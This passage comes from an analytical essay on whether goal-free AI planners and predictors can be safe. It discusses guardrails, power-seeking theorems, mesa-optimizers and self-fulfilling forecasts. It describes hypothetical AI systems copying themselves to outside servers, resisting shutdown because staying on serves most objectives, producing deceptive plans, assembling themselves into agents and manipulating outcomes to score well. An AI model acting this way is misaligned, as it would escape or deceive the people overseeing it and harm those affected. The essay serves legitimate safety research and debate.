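where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold. For instance, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

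H can be an escape from human oversight, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A guardrail of this kind could stop Max H's search from starting a copy of itself, even if the user's evaluation function doesn't rule that out. But the protection depends on the Predictor forecasting the harm honestly, and training might by bad luck produce a Predictor that doesn't.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on this risk. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H, as the ideal reasoner would estimate them, by more than a set amount. They then group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. The bound is

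Pr(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Before training, when the network's parameters are random, some share of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the risk, which is the average of those shares over all the bands. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

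The argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper gives a reason to expect each to be small. For C, it is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm. For R, it is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

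The weakest part of this calculation, which Bengio and colleagues offer only as a heuristic, is the assumption that errors are independent. A network that has learned one wrong rule, for example that warm reassurance never hurts anybody, could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The share of dangerous Predictors would then be close to the share that has learned the rule, which might not be small. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem, and write that the rarity they rely on can disappear if harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss. They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

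The theorem also doesn't cover hazards that the data fail to reveal, because it measures danger by the ideal reasoner's estimates. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or agents that somebody builds on top of one. The authors specify what rewriting the training text must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it.

Public statements about Scientist AI have been more confident than this. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. Introducing a 2026 interview with him, Rob Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt both the technical case and whether it will arrive in time. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way and far from finished. The guarantee is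 a mathematical result that depends on assumptions nobody has yet verified for a large trained system.

### Whether the system may plan at all

All of these proposals try to remove goals for the world that persist from one request to the next. They differ mainly in how much the system may do. Karnofsky's tool does the planning itself, since it calculates the best action for any parameter it receives, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-author treat planning as a component that others can use. porby's predictor produces a plan by predicting what a planner would write, and the planner it imitates may well have goals. Byrnes's oracle and Bengio's Predictor only answer questions, so a person or a separate program has to turn the answers into a plan.

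Max H's design requires both prediction and planning. The world model predicts, so the arguments of porby and Bengio apply to it fairly directly. The pruning heuristic has to choose actions that lead to a high score, and an obvious way to train it is to reward the choices that did so. Bengio and colleagues keep this kind of reward, which depends on consequences, out of the Predictor's training. The design's builders could instead train the heuristic to predict what skilled human planners would choose, but it might then pick up some of those planners' other aims and not become much better than they are at planning.

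Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another approach. They don't require the generator in Scientist AI to be neutral, because a neutral estimator evaluates the hypotheses and arguments it proposes. A planner built this way could use a heuristic with goals of its own, provided that the guardrail caught its harmful suggestions. Such a planner might be safe, but its safety would come from the guardrail. The halting argument would not apply to it, because one of its parts might prefer to keep running.

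## The view that the danger is in the plans

Even if nothing inside a planner has goals, the plans it returns may be dangerous. Suppose somebody asks for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible within a year. A strong search might return a plan to take most of the world's steel and electricity for paperclip factories, because that plan scores higher than one that leaves them to other people. The plan would have this effect no matter who followed it, even if they didn't understand it.

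### Explaining a plan to the user

Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in 2012, when he replied to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. He pointed to four parts that Karnofsky's pseudocode for the tool names without saying how they work:

- a part that understands what the user wants
- a world model
- a part that finds good plans without examining every possible action
- a part that explains the chosen plan to the user

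An agent also needs the first three, so Yudkowsky thought the two would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside.

When a program finds plans without examining every action, the plan the user gets depends partly on the objective and partly on which plans are easy for the program to produce. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anybody can count the moves in a solution, but by his account researchers needed about 30 years to show that some positions require 20 moves and to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He concluded that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it very different from a larger route finder.

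A pure agent could do without the explanation, and Armstrong's worry about summaries applies to it. If the chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of move sequences, so a user could only read a summary. Adding "the user must understand the plan" to the objective creates other problems. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then takes his own life, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. Dropping accuracy from the objective doesn't help, because a false report then scores well whenever believing it leads people to do something useful.

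Yudkowsky claimed that the builders of a planning tool would need the same specialists as the builders of an agent, people who can read a formula and notice that it rewards the report given to the patient. He did not claim that a planning tool was the wrong thing to build.

### What the planning oracle fixes and what it leaves

The formula for Yudkowsky's planning oracle removes one of these rewards. It scores each plan by its expected utility U, assuming that people carry the plan out, so flattering the operators or hiding a plan's drawbacks to get it approved does not raise the plan's score.

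The formula still counts every other effect of the text on its readers. The report to the patient contains no instructions, so anything he does counts as obeying it, and his reaction to it still raises the score. To exclude these effects, the builders would have to score each plan as if people carried it out but were not otherwise changed by reading it, and it isn't obvious how to write that down.

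The formula also covers only the people who are supposed to follow the plan. A plan for a vaccination campaign might tell officials to frighten parents with invented stories. The oracle has no reason to deceive the officials into adopting the plan, but deceiving the parents improves the plan if frightened parents bring more children to the clinics.

Assuming full obedience causes another problem when people may give up halfway. The oracle ranks the first of the two plans compared earlier, which saves 1,000 lives if people follow it, above the second, which saves 600. If a half-finished version of the first plan saves nobody, a town that abandons it would have done better with the second.

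Most importantly, the formula does not change U. If U rewards paperclips, the oracle prints the plan that would produce the most paperclips if people obeyed it, and it can assume they would obey even steps that any sensible person would refuse. People might refuse those steps in practice, but only if they can recognise what the steps would do.

Eli, a commenter on the 2012 reply, proposed a design that tries to deal with the content of plans. A language component interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. A simulator generates many plans that reach the goal, and a model of the user ranks them by how much the user will like them. Eli considered ranking them by how likely the user is to approve them, but noticed that this would reward deception. The user, or teams of users, can then explore a simulation of the best plans, with warnings about the consequences they would probably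 mind most. Eli admits that a consequence missing from the model of the user could escape both the ranking and the warnings, and recommends choosing reversible plans. The design also requires solving four open problems, including how to keep the simulator from finding plans that exploit the model's blind spots.

### Ngo's counter-proposals

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated in a series of online conversations whether a safer kind of system could do the most important work. Ngo expected that people could build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. Yudkowsky thought that once anybody had built AI as general as a human mind, others would soon be able to build versions that destroy the world, perhaps within three months to two years. Somebody would therefore have to use an early system for a "pivotal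 act", something powerful enough to prevent this, and he judged every proposal by whether it could accomplish such an act.

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on mathematics. Ngo thought that a system trained only to prove theorems could far surpass people without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky found this plausible. A computer can check a machine-readable proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. Yudkowsky said that if such a proof of some theorem would save the world, he would turn to that research at once, but he knew of no theorem whose proof would be a pivotal act.

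Ngo then suggested scientific problems. Yudkowsky replied that science involves three things that formal proofs can avoid: people have to understand and judge the answers, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and if it designs experiments, it is already searching for actions with particular consequences. He conceded that a system that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be less dangerous, but again saw no pivotal act it could be used for.

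Ngo also suggested training a system on tasks lasting hours or days, so that it would lose track of what it was doing if it tried to pursue anything for a month. Yudkowsky thought this precaution was sensible but not sufficient. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had learned to use about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier text and then turned out to work with about 4,000.

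Yudkowsky expected the first truly dangerous system to have a setting that could be turned up to make it more dangerous. He named MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that runs a tree search using a learned world model, because its operators can make it search deeper without retraining it. GPT-3, the language model of the time, had no such setting, though developers have since given language models something similar by letting them work longer before answering. A planner like Max H's has it from the start, so testing it at one search depth may reveal little about the plans it would return at a greater one.

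### Plans that people carry out

Ngo also proposed general systems that state plans for a goal people specify but don't execute them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised the debate for a newsletter that November, and he and Yudkowsky narrowed the disagreement through correspondence and chat.

Shah took Yudkowsky's view to be that not letting the system carry out its plans would be only a small improvement, because a badly aimed plan that nobody understands can cause extinction even when people carry it out. Yudkowsky thought even this overstated the benefit. If the plans are powerful enough for people to save the world with them, he answered, leaving the execution to people is no significant improvement. If they are too weak to have such large consequences, the system might as well be a rock. He also objected to the statement that no "agent" had wanted the goal, and said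 he would rather describe the danger without that word.

Shah was more hopeful. A plan that people carry out can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that they don't notice where it is leading. Having people carry out the plans therefore raises the level of intelligence at which a planner becomes that dangerous. Shah thought there was a fair chance that a planner below that level could do enough to protect the world. He also thought plans might well be aimed at good enough goals without much special effort.

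Yudkowsky suspected that hope for a safe planner depends on never giving a specific example. People imagine the planner supplying complete instructions for microscopic machines when asked how useful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. The instructions might specify positions for trillions of atoms, and nobody could check what they were all meant to do. Shah suggested tools that translate the activity inside neural networks into human concepts. Yudkowsky replied that better tools would mostly give people stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them, without giving them a way to stop it. Shah complained that stories of disaster are vague about how people come to build a misaligned superintelligence.

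Yudkowsky's choice between a dangerous plan and a rock is convincing only if plans get harder to check as they get more powerful. That isn't always the case, since a machine-readable proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. A vaccine distribution schedule is somewhere in between, because officials can check that it never sends out more doses than they have, but can't so easily check how the public will react to it. Much of the dispute depends on how many of the most useful plans are like proofs and how many are like the instructions for the machines, which nobody in the exchange shows.

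Shah's argument also depends on people continuing to read the plans. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that software rarely waits for approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without it, because human advice would cost too much or add too little. If reviewers of a planner's output usually find nothing wrong, their employers will be tempted to drop the review for the same reasons.

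### An answer that builds an agent

The most detailed story illustrating the argument is in Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). It describes a language model with superb intuition that seems incapable of plotting anything. The model has no wants or memory, can manage only the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent human thought at a time, and has no indication that it is a language model except that the prompt mentions one.

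A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model writes a program of a few lines, which does three things:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. It asks the model, separately for each idea, for code that would put the idea into practice.
3. It runs all of the code.

The user reads the program and decides not to run it. The program is a good answer to the question, because one good way to get a difficult thing done is to set up something that keeps trying. The model needs no hidden motive to produce it. The program does the same job as the joining code in Max H's planner, but here the model wrote it.

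Veedrac then imagines that the user does run it. The code might crash, or it might place a dozen orders for paperclips. But one copy of the model might infer that it is part of a larger, poorly coordinated effort, and propose programs that track the time remaining and pass information to later copies. Other copies improve those programs. One branch starts keeping its results in a database, outperforms the other branches and shuts them down. By then the whole system is a very powerful agent, although its only intelligent component is the original, unchanged model.

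Veedrac thinks the danger comes from optimality, meaning being extremely good at general tasks, because it brings dangerous things within reach. An agent is merely an effective way of using them. Even if the user forbids the program and only asks for advice about running a factory, the advice may lead to self-replicating machines that somebody could later misuse. The LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reports a similar opinion from a conversation partner named John, who thinks the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" and that people wrongly place it in the AI that makes the decisions.

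The weakest part of the story is the step from a crude program to a coordinated one. Each improvement is possible, but Veedrac gives no reason to think a chain of them is more likely than a crash, and says too little about the model's actual abilities for a reader to judge. It is easier to believe that somebody would run the code. One commenter pointed out that hobbyists were already connecting GPT-3 to their computers' command lines.

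In the discussion of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a commenter objected that most extremely optimised outputs are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous technology, but the output is only a number. Veedrac replied that this output is safe because the task leaves so little room for choice, whereas the best possible way to *make* the measurement could involve almost anything. By that standard, a planner's output is among the riskier kinds, because a plan may contain any action in the world model.

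Another objection was that planning and acting are harder to separate than the story suggests, because people carrying out a plan have to keep thinking as they go. Veedrac answered that the model in the story produces its steps one at a time, and that thinking of a good next action is still different from taking it. Both points fit the robot arm described earlier, which plans again after every movement. Its planner can be free of goals, but the loop that calls the planner and moves the arm behaves like an agent.

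### Four changes that keep every part harmless

In *steering systems*, Max H accepts that the tree-search design does useful work safely while its parts are weak and its evaluation function is well chosen. The post then lists four things that somebody might do next:

- *Install a better world model.* The search can look further ahead accurately and doesn't need to test as many actions in the real world.
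- *Install a better pruning heuristic.* The search spends its time on more effective plans.
- *Give the system more time, more computing power or more initial resources.* The same parts can then examine and carry out plans that were previously out of reach.
- *Supply a bad evaluation function.* Somebody might do this by accident, or just to see what happens, in the belief that they can halt the system if it goes wrong.

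The first three changes make the system better at reaching whatever the evaluation function rewards, and the fourth changes what it rewards. None of them gives any part a goal. Once the trained models exist, a single researcher could make any of these changes in an afternoon, because the code that joins the models is so short. An inspector who had approved the old world model might approve the new one too, because it also only predicts.

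The belief in the fourth item is nearly the conclusion of the halting argument, which Max H put forward later that year. The item and the argument are consistent, since a system can cause great damage before anybody halts it, even if no part of it would resist being halted. But someone who accepts the argument may become more willing to try a doubtful evaluation function, which Max H had already listed as one way a disaster could begin.

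How dangerous the four changes are depends on how far a search has to look before it finds a catastrophic plan. Max H expects that it won't have to look very far. The laws of physics allow much more than the rules of chess do, and biotechnology, computer viruses and deception can all accomplish a great deal. Max H thinks the truly dangerous strategies require only slightly more than human ability, but gives no estimate to support this intuition. In the same post, Max H acknowledges that others think these strategies require far more, and that this may be the real disagreement. If the others are right, the changes would produce many systems that fail in visible and limited ways before they produced one that fails catastrophically.

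### No reason to check

In the same comment as the halting argument, Max H warned of a risk of accidents that arises *because* nothing in the system has goals. porby's *FAQ* had listed deliberate and accidental misuse by people. Max H thought that porby's description of accidental misuse still assumed a system in full control of what it was doing, whereas a system might also lose control of itself.

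Max H illustrates this by imagining the AI's own analysis after such a disaster. The AI had been reasonably sure that its actions were safe, and had even proved a few things about them. It could have thought harder about side effects, but had no motive to because it didn't want anything. It was far better than any human at inventing microscopic machines but only slightly better at being careful. Max H would not expect this kind of mistake from a careful superintelligence with goals, since an accident on that scale would probably ruin those goals too.

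The grocery search shows how the carelessness could come about. If two plans both meet the user's conditions, and one of them also crashes the supermarket's website, both score 100, and the search returns whichever it reaches first. The world model would have to do extra work to predict the crash, and this would not affect the score. The code would treat a much larger accident the same way. The system does more checking only if a person has built it in, through the evaluation function or a separate procedure.

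porby agreed that all of this could happen, but classed it as accidental misuse by humans. On this view, the disaster would mean that people had failed to turn the goal-agnostic system into an agent that refuses to take huge, irrevocable actions until it is sure enough, and that probably consults people first. porby added that an agent made in this way would almost certainly not be goal-agnostic itself, even though the machinery running it was. The benefit of the goal-agnostic foundation is that people can use its abilities to help them aim the agent well.

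The classification matters less than the remedy. A system that reliably checks for side effects behaves as if it preferred some outcomes to others, whatever the user has asked for. If porby's remedy works by creating an agent with such preferences, the halting argument needs further support to cover it, because the argument depends on nothing in the system being goal-directed. The builders might avoid this problem by putting the checks in a fixed procedure outside the search, as Bengio and colleagues do with their guardrail. Otherwise they have to choose between a planner that doesn't reliably check for side effects and one with something like a goal.

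### Counting objectives

These arguments rely on the claim that plans for very different objectives tend to share dangerous steps. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical version of the claim that doesn't mention desires.

Take a system that can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it reach X or Y. An objective gives the three end states the scores 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the system goes for the highest. There are six possible orders:

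| Score of "off" | Score of X | Score of Y | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Four of the six objectives in the table, or two thirds, favour staying on, though none of them includes survival. Staying on is the better choice more often because it keeps two end states within reach instead of one. If staying on gives access to k end states, "off" ranks first in one of every k + 1 orderings, so the share that favours staying on is k/(k + 1). With 99 such states, the share is 99%.

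The theorem extends this to systems that don't maximise anything. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that a system brings about an outcome in the set A when its parameter is θ. In the table, θ is the list of scores, A contains only "off", and B contains X and Y. A permutation φ rearranges the parameter, for example by swapping the scores of "off" and X. The system is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a φ such that, for every θ,

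f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

In words, whenever the parameter makes the system favour A, the same rearrangement makes it favour B.

Often several rearrangements do this. Suppose there are n of them, and they never produce the same new parameter twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove by counting that, among all the rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. Each parameter that favours A yields n that favour B, and no two yield the same one. In the table, n is 2, because swapping "off" with X or with Y turns the first row into the third and the sixth, and the second row into the fourth and the fifth.

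A system can also be retargetable without comparing outcomes. An example is a system that shuts down if its parameter is 1 and stays on if the parameter is any number from 2 to 6. A system that shuts down regardless of its parameter is not retargetable.

A user-supplied evaluation function is this kind of parameter. The user can rearrange the scores while the world model, the heuristic and the code stay the same, and a good planner will then find a way to reach whichever outcome now scores highest. Turner and Tadepalli expect strong planning algorithms to be retargetable for this reason, and speculate that systems become more retargetable as they become more impressive. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an older learning algorithm, DQN, couldn't learn to leave the first room whatever reward it received, so changing the reward couldn't redirect it to another room, whereas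 an algorithm that explores well can be redirected. A planner with a replaceable evaluation function is attractive mainly because it can serve any objective, and that is also why it falls within the theorem's scope.

Whether most orderings favour survival depends on what the objective scores. Suppose the character in the game has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the objective scores first actions, four fifths of the orderings favour another action, and the character dies. If it scores the final state of the game, most orderings favour climbing down, because surviving keeps many more final states reachable. Max H's evaluation function scores states of the world, so the second case applies.

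### How much follows from the count

The theorem is about the share of rearrangements, and users don't choose objectives by drawing rearrangements at random. Someone who wants groceries by six writes an evaluation function that rewards that outcome. One of its rearrangements rewards an empty doorstep and a crashed website, which nobody would request. Users might ask mostly for modest things that require no special power, or mostly for ambitious things that do. The theorem doesn't establish which, and it can't be used to make predictions about any single request.

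Ties weaken the result further, and an evaluation function that only distinguishes success from failure produces many of them. Suppose two of the three end states in the example count as success and the third as failure. In two of the three possible arrangements, "off" and one other state succeed, so the system has no reason to prefer staying on. In the third, X and Y succeed and "off" does not. More arrangements favour staying on than shutting down, as the theorem requires, but most favour neither. Many everyday requests are probably like this. For example, groceries on a doorstep are equally good whether or not the planner is still running.

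Staying on is also very different from taking power from people. In this mathematics, a system seeks power if it moves to states from which it could serve a wide range of objectives, so leaving the first room of a video game counts as seeking power. To disempower humanity, a system would need a world model that contains the relevant actions and a search strong enough to find them. Max H and others had only intuitions about whether a planner would have both. If a planner only prints its plans, the extra options would at first go to whoever carries them out.

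Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They also list cases in which their results don't apply or give no cause for concern, such as when a system isn't retargetable or its interests match those of humans. They didn't see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the system can only partly observe, which arguably describes the real world.

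Philosophers have since disputed how much such results establish. J. Dmitri Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires do favour choices that leave more options open later, but considers this at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He doubts that the claim is much use for prediction, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's final goals. He thinks it is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly complete power.

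## The view that capable components will acquire goals

The halting argument depends on the world model and pruning heuristic having no goals, and several writers doubt that these components will stay free of goals as they improve. Some think goals will arise inside the components, because of how people train them or because hard problems require it. Others think people will add goals on purpose, because agents are more useful. If the first group is right, a careful builder could end up with a goal-directed planner by accident. If only the second group is right, a careful builder may avoid this, but few people may choose to build such a planner.

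### A search that training puts inside a network

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs score well, and a network can produce such outputs by running a search of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a network that does this a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

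They expect training to produce learned optimizers mainly when tasks are very varied, and they give a small model of why. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the range of options. Suppose that training has B bits to spend and that there are N kinds of task, each needing a different approach. Bits spent on ready-made habits have to be divided among the N tasks. A built-in search that contributes x bits costs f(x) to create, but it helps with whichever task comes up. Each task therefore gets

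(B − f(x))/N + x.

Let B be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With two kinds of task, the best value of x is 1, and the search adds only half a bit to the 5,000 bits per task that habits alone would give. With 200 kinds, the best value is 100, so the search uses the whole budget and gives each task 100 bits, twice what habits alone would give. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model contains many questionable simplifications.

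They also name other conditions that make search more or less likely. A preference for short programs favours search, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Tasks that involve people also favour it, because a network that can reason about how people pursue their aims could reuse the same machinery to pursue an aim itself. A penalty on running time makes search less likely.

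A pruning heuristic that can serve any user and a world model that has to predict people both meet most of these conditions. Yudkowsky describes a similar hypothetical case, in which designers reward a system only for what its policies achieve. The best policies turn out to work by modelling consequences inside the network, where the designers can't see it happening.

If training does produce an optimizer, its objective may differ from the one that the training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until a maze has a blue door. A pruning heuristic could go wrong in the same way. If it were trained on shopping tasks, and all the successful ones ended on an order confirmation page, it might learn to aim for confirmation pages.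 The program might then buy something when a user asked only for the lowest price, and the evaluation function's low score for that state would come too late to prevent the purchase.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a remedy that Max H's planner already includes. If programmers write the search by hand, as they did for AlphaZero, a network gains less from learning to search. Giving the system its objective explicitly also leaves less for the network to infer.

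This helps, but the demand for fast answers works against it. Max H conceded that a crude heuristic is enough only when the search has unlimited time. The further ahead the heuristic can look by itself, the fewer branches the code has to examine, so developers who want speed will tend to move the search from the code into the network. They could penalise the network for slow calls, but that makes any optimizer inside it more likely to aim at something quick to compute, like confirmation pages, rather than work out what the user's objective requires.

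A learned search could also work without a lasting goal. The heuristic receives the evaluation function as an input, so a search inside it could use that function as its objective and end when the call ends. Training on a wide enough range of objectives would favour this kind of search, since a heuristic that always pursued one of them would do badly on the rest. The argument that capable components will acquire goals makes it unsafe to assume that the parts have none of their own, but it does not show that they will. In 2019 the argument was almost entirely theoretical, and researchers have since begun to look for planning inside trained networks.

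### Choosing what to compute next

A search that can't examine every possibility needs a way to select which ones to examine. Yudkowsky uses this to object to systems that only estimate probabilities and never look for the best course of action. Such a system might be unable to manage its own reasoning, because it "can't use consequentialism to select the best thought to think next", meaning it can't choose thoughts by their expected results. It would then fail to become capable, or it would lose to designs that do choose this way. Yudkowsky offers this as a hypothetical example of a design that is safe but useless.

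Existing systems choose their computations and gain a lot from doing so. AlphaZero spends more of its search on the moves that its network rates highly. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern collects many other cases in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. For example, a network with an attention mechanism learns which parts of its input to process most, and one with adaptive computation also learns how long to keep working on a problem. Gwern counts these choices as a kind of agency.

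This is a very limited kind of consequentialism, however. AlphaZero's rule for dividing up its effort is good at finding strong moves with a fixed amount of computation, but it can choose only among board positions. The same rule would be worrying if its options included renting a second computer, since that would also produce stronger moves. Yudkowsky's objection therefore gives a reason to expect something consequentialist inside any strong planner. How dangerous that is depends mostly on whether it chooses only among calculations or also among actions in the world.

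Even a search that chooses only among calculations can affect other programs, at least in a story from an online discussion. One participant had pointed out that superhuman chess programs have never tried to shut down other programs to get more computing power. Another replied by describing how a program like AlphaZero could learn to:

1. The search stores the positions it examines, so examining many different moves takes a lot of memory.
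2. The programmer has forgotten to set a limit, or has set it too high, and the computer runs out.
3. The operating system frees some memory by killing a program, which may not be the one that used it all up.
4. With more memory available, the chess search examines more positions and plays better.
5. Training reinforces the habit of searching very widely early in the game.

The network never represents the other programs and has no move that refers to them. The storyteller admitted that AlphaZero's network might not pick up the benefit, because it only estimates results and move probabilities. A network that controlled how the search expands would be more likely to pick it up.

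The first participant replied that the story is an example of a leaky abstraction, a simplified description that leaves out details that matter. The description "a tree search over chess moves" leaves out the program's memory use. Someone reading the code with memory in mind could fix the problem by capping how much the program may use, and no theorem about goal-directed systems would have helped them find it.

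That seems right. If the programmer sets a cap, the trained program simply searches within it, whereas a program aiming to get rid of its rivals would look for another way to do so. (Further training might find another flaw in the set-up, but only by trial and error.) The story does raise a problem for the halting argument. If the operating system kills the program an operator uses to stop the search, the search becomes harder to halt, although nothing in it has a preference about being halted.

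### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares argues that AIs able to solve long-horizon tasks tend to have goals (*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, 2023). He says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. In his example, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

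A long project in the real world runs into repeated surprises, and a system will finish it only if it returns to the same target after each one. Soares therefore regards being good at long tasks and having wants as nearly the same thing. On this view, people who are relieved that language models don't pursue long-term aims and people who are disappointed that the models can't run a company are reacting to the same limitation.

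Soares also claims, admitting that he gives even less argument for this, that the target need not be the one the system was trained on or asked for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans wanted good meals and warm nights, and later invented birth control. If a system with the wrong target has become good at getting past obstacles, people who try to shut it down are another obstacle for it to get past.

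A little evidence links adaptability to long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports preliminary results from simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But models that are better overall tend to do better on most tests, so a high correlation between two tests isn't surprising. The adaptability test also didn't measure whether a model keeps pursuing a target that nobody has given it.

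porby accepted most of Soares's argument and his definition, but reworded the central step. A system that keeps returning to a target will tend to reach it more often than one that doesn't. This is a comparison between systems, and it doesn't give any particular system an internal reason to become more persistent. Evolution turns the first into something like the second, because it keeps the organisms that do best. Training that rewards only a distant result may do so too, and porby agreed that such training would almost guarantee unintended goals. In porby's view, training on prediction avoids this because it corrects the network on every word.

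Other participants in the discussion disagreed about how much the definition covers. Suppose somebody repeatedly asks a language model for a way past the latest obstacle and connects its answers to machinery. One participant thought the combined system would want things by Soares's definition, but the model alone would not. He or she also thought the system's wanting was not the kind that arguments about AI risk depend on. A defender of the post replied that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies would be very safe, but would still count as wanting things.

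A planner with a user-supplied objective is very close to that case. With its evaluation function filled in, Max H's program wants groceries in the behaviourist sense, since its search moved from one supermarket to another. Soares's argument therefore counts mainly against the premise about the whole system. It applies to a part only if that part has to handle a long task by itself. The world model and the evaluation function don't, since each handles one query at a time. The pruning heuristic might, because it can return the first step of a plan that takes weeks, and later calls have to continue that plan.

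In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he used to reason that language models are useful without having goals, and that people could rely on this. He thinks he was right about the models of the time, but wrong to expect the same of future models that can do research. He now believes that a system can get past new obstacles only if it chooses its actions because of the outcome they are meant to produce.

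A later review of Soares's post called its main insight important but familiar, and listed three ways long tasks could be done without disaster. The system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough for that to prevail over its other goals when they conflict. Its builders could give it a kind of wanting that doesn't extend to betraying them. Or people could avoid building systems that do long tasks on their own, for example by keeping a person in the loop. The halting argument can use only the third, since the first two accept that the system has goals.

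### Predictions that make themselves true

Although world models look safer than pruning heuristics because they only forecast, people act on forecasts, and their actions can change the outcome being forecast. In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the makers of a prediction machine worry that it will come to favour self-fulfilling prophecies.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the incentive mathematically. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Their example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money in response, so if the AI announces probability p, the actual probability becomes

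f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2.

Three announcements come out exactly right: 10%, 60% and 90%. A common proper rule, the quadratic score, gives the forecaster 2pᵢ − Σpⱼ², where pᵢ is the probability it announced for what then happened and the sum covers all the outcomes. Applied to the bank, the rule gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
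| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run nearly certain but still leaves the forecast inaccurate. Outcomes that are close to certain are easier to predict, so the rule rewards a forecaster for pushing the bank towards one extreme. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never matches the forecaster's real beliefs. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs rules for yes-or-no questions that don't. Oesterheld and colleagues show that rules for such questions can bring the best forecast as close as desired to an honest one if the forecaster's influence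 is limited. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a planner's world model has to distinguish many.

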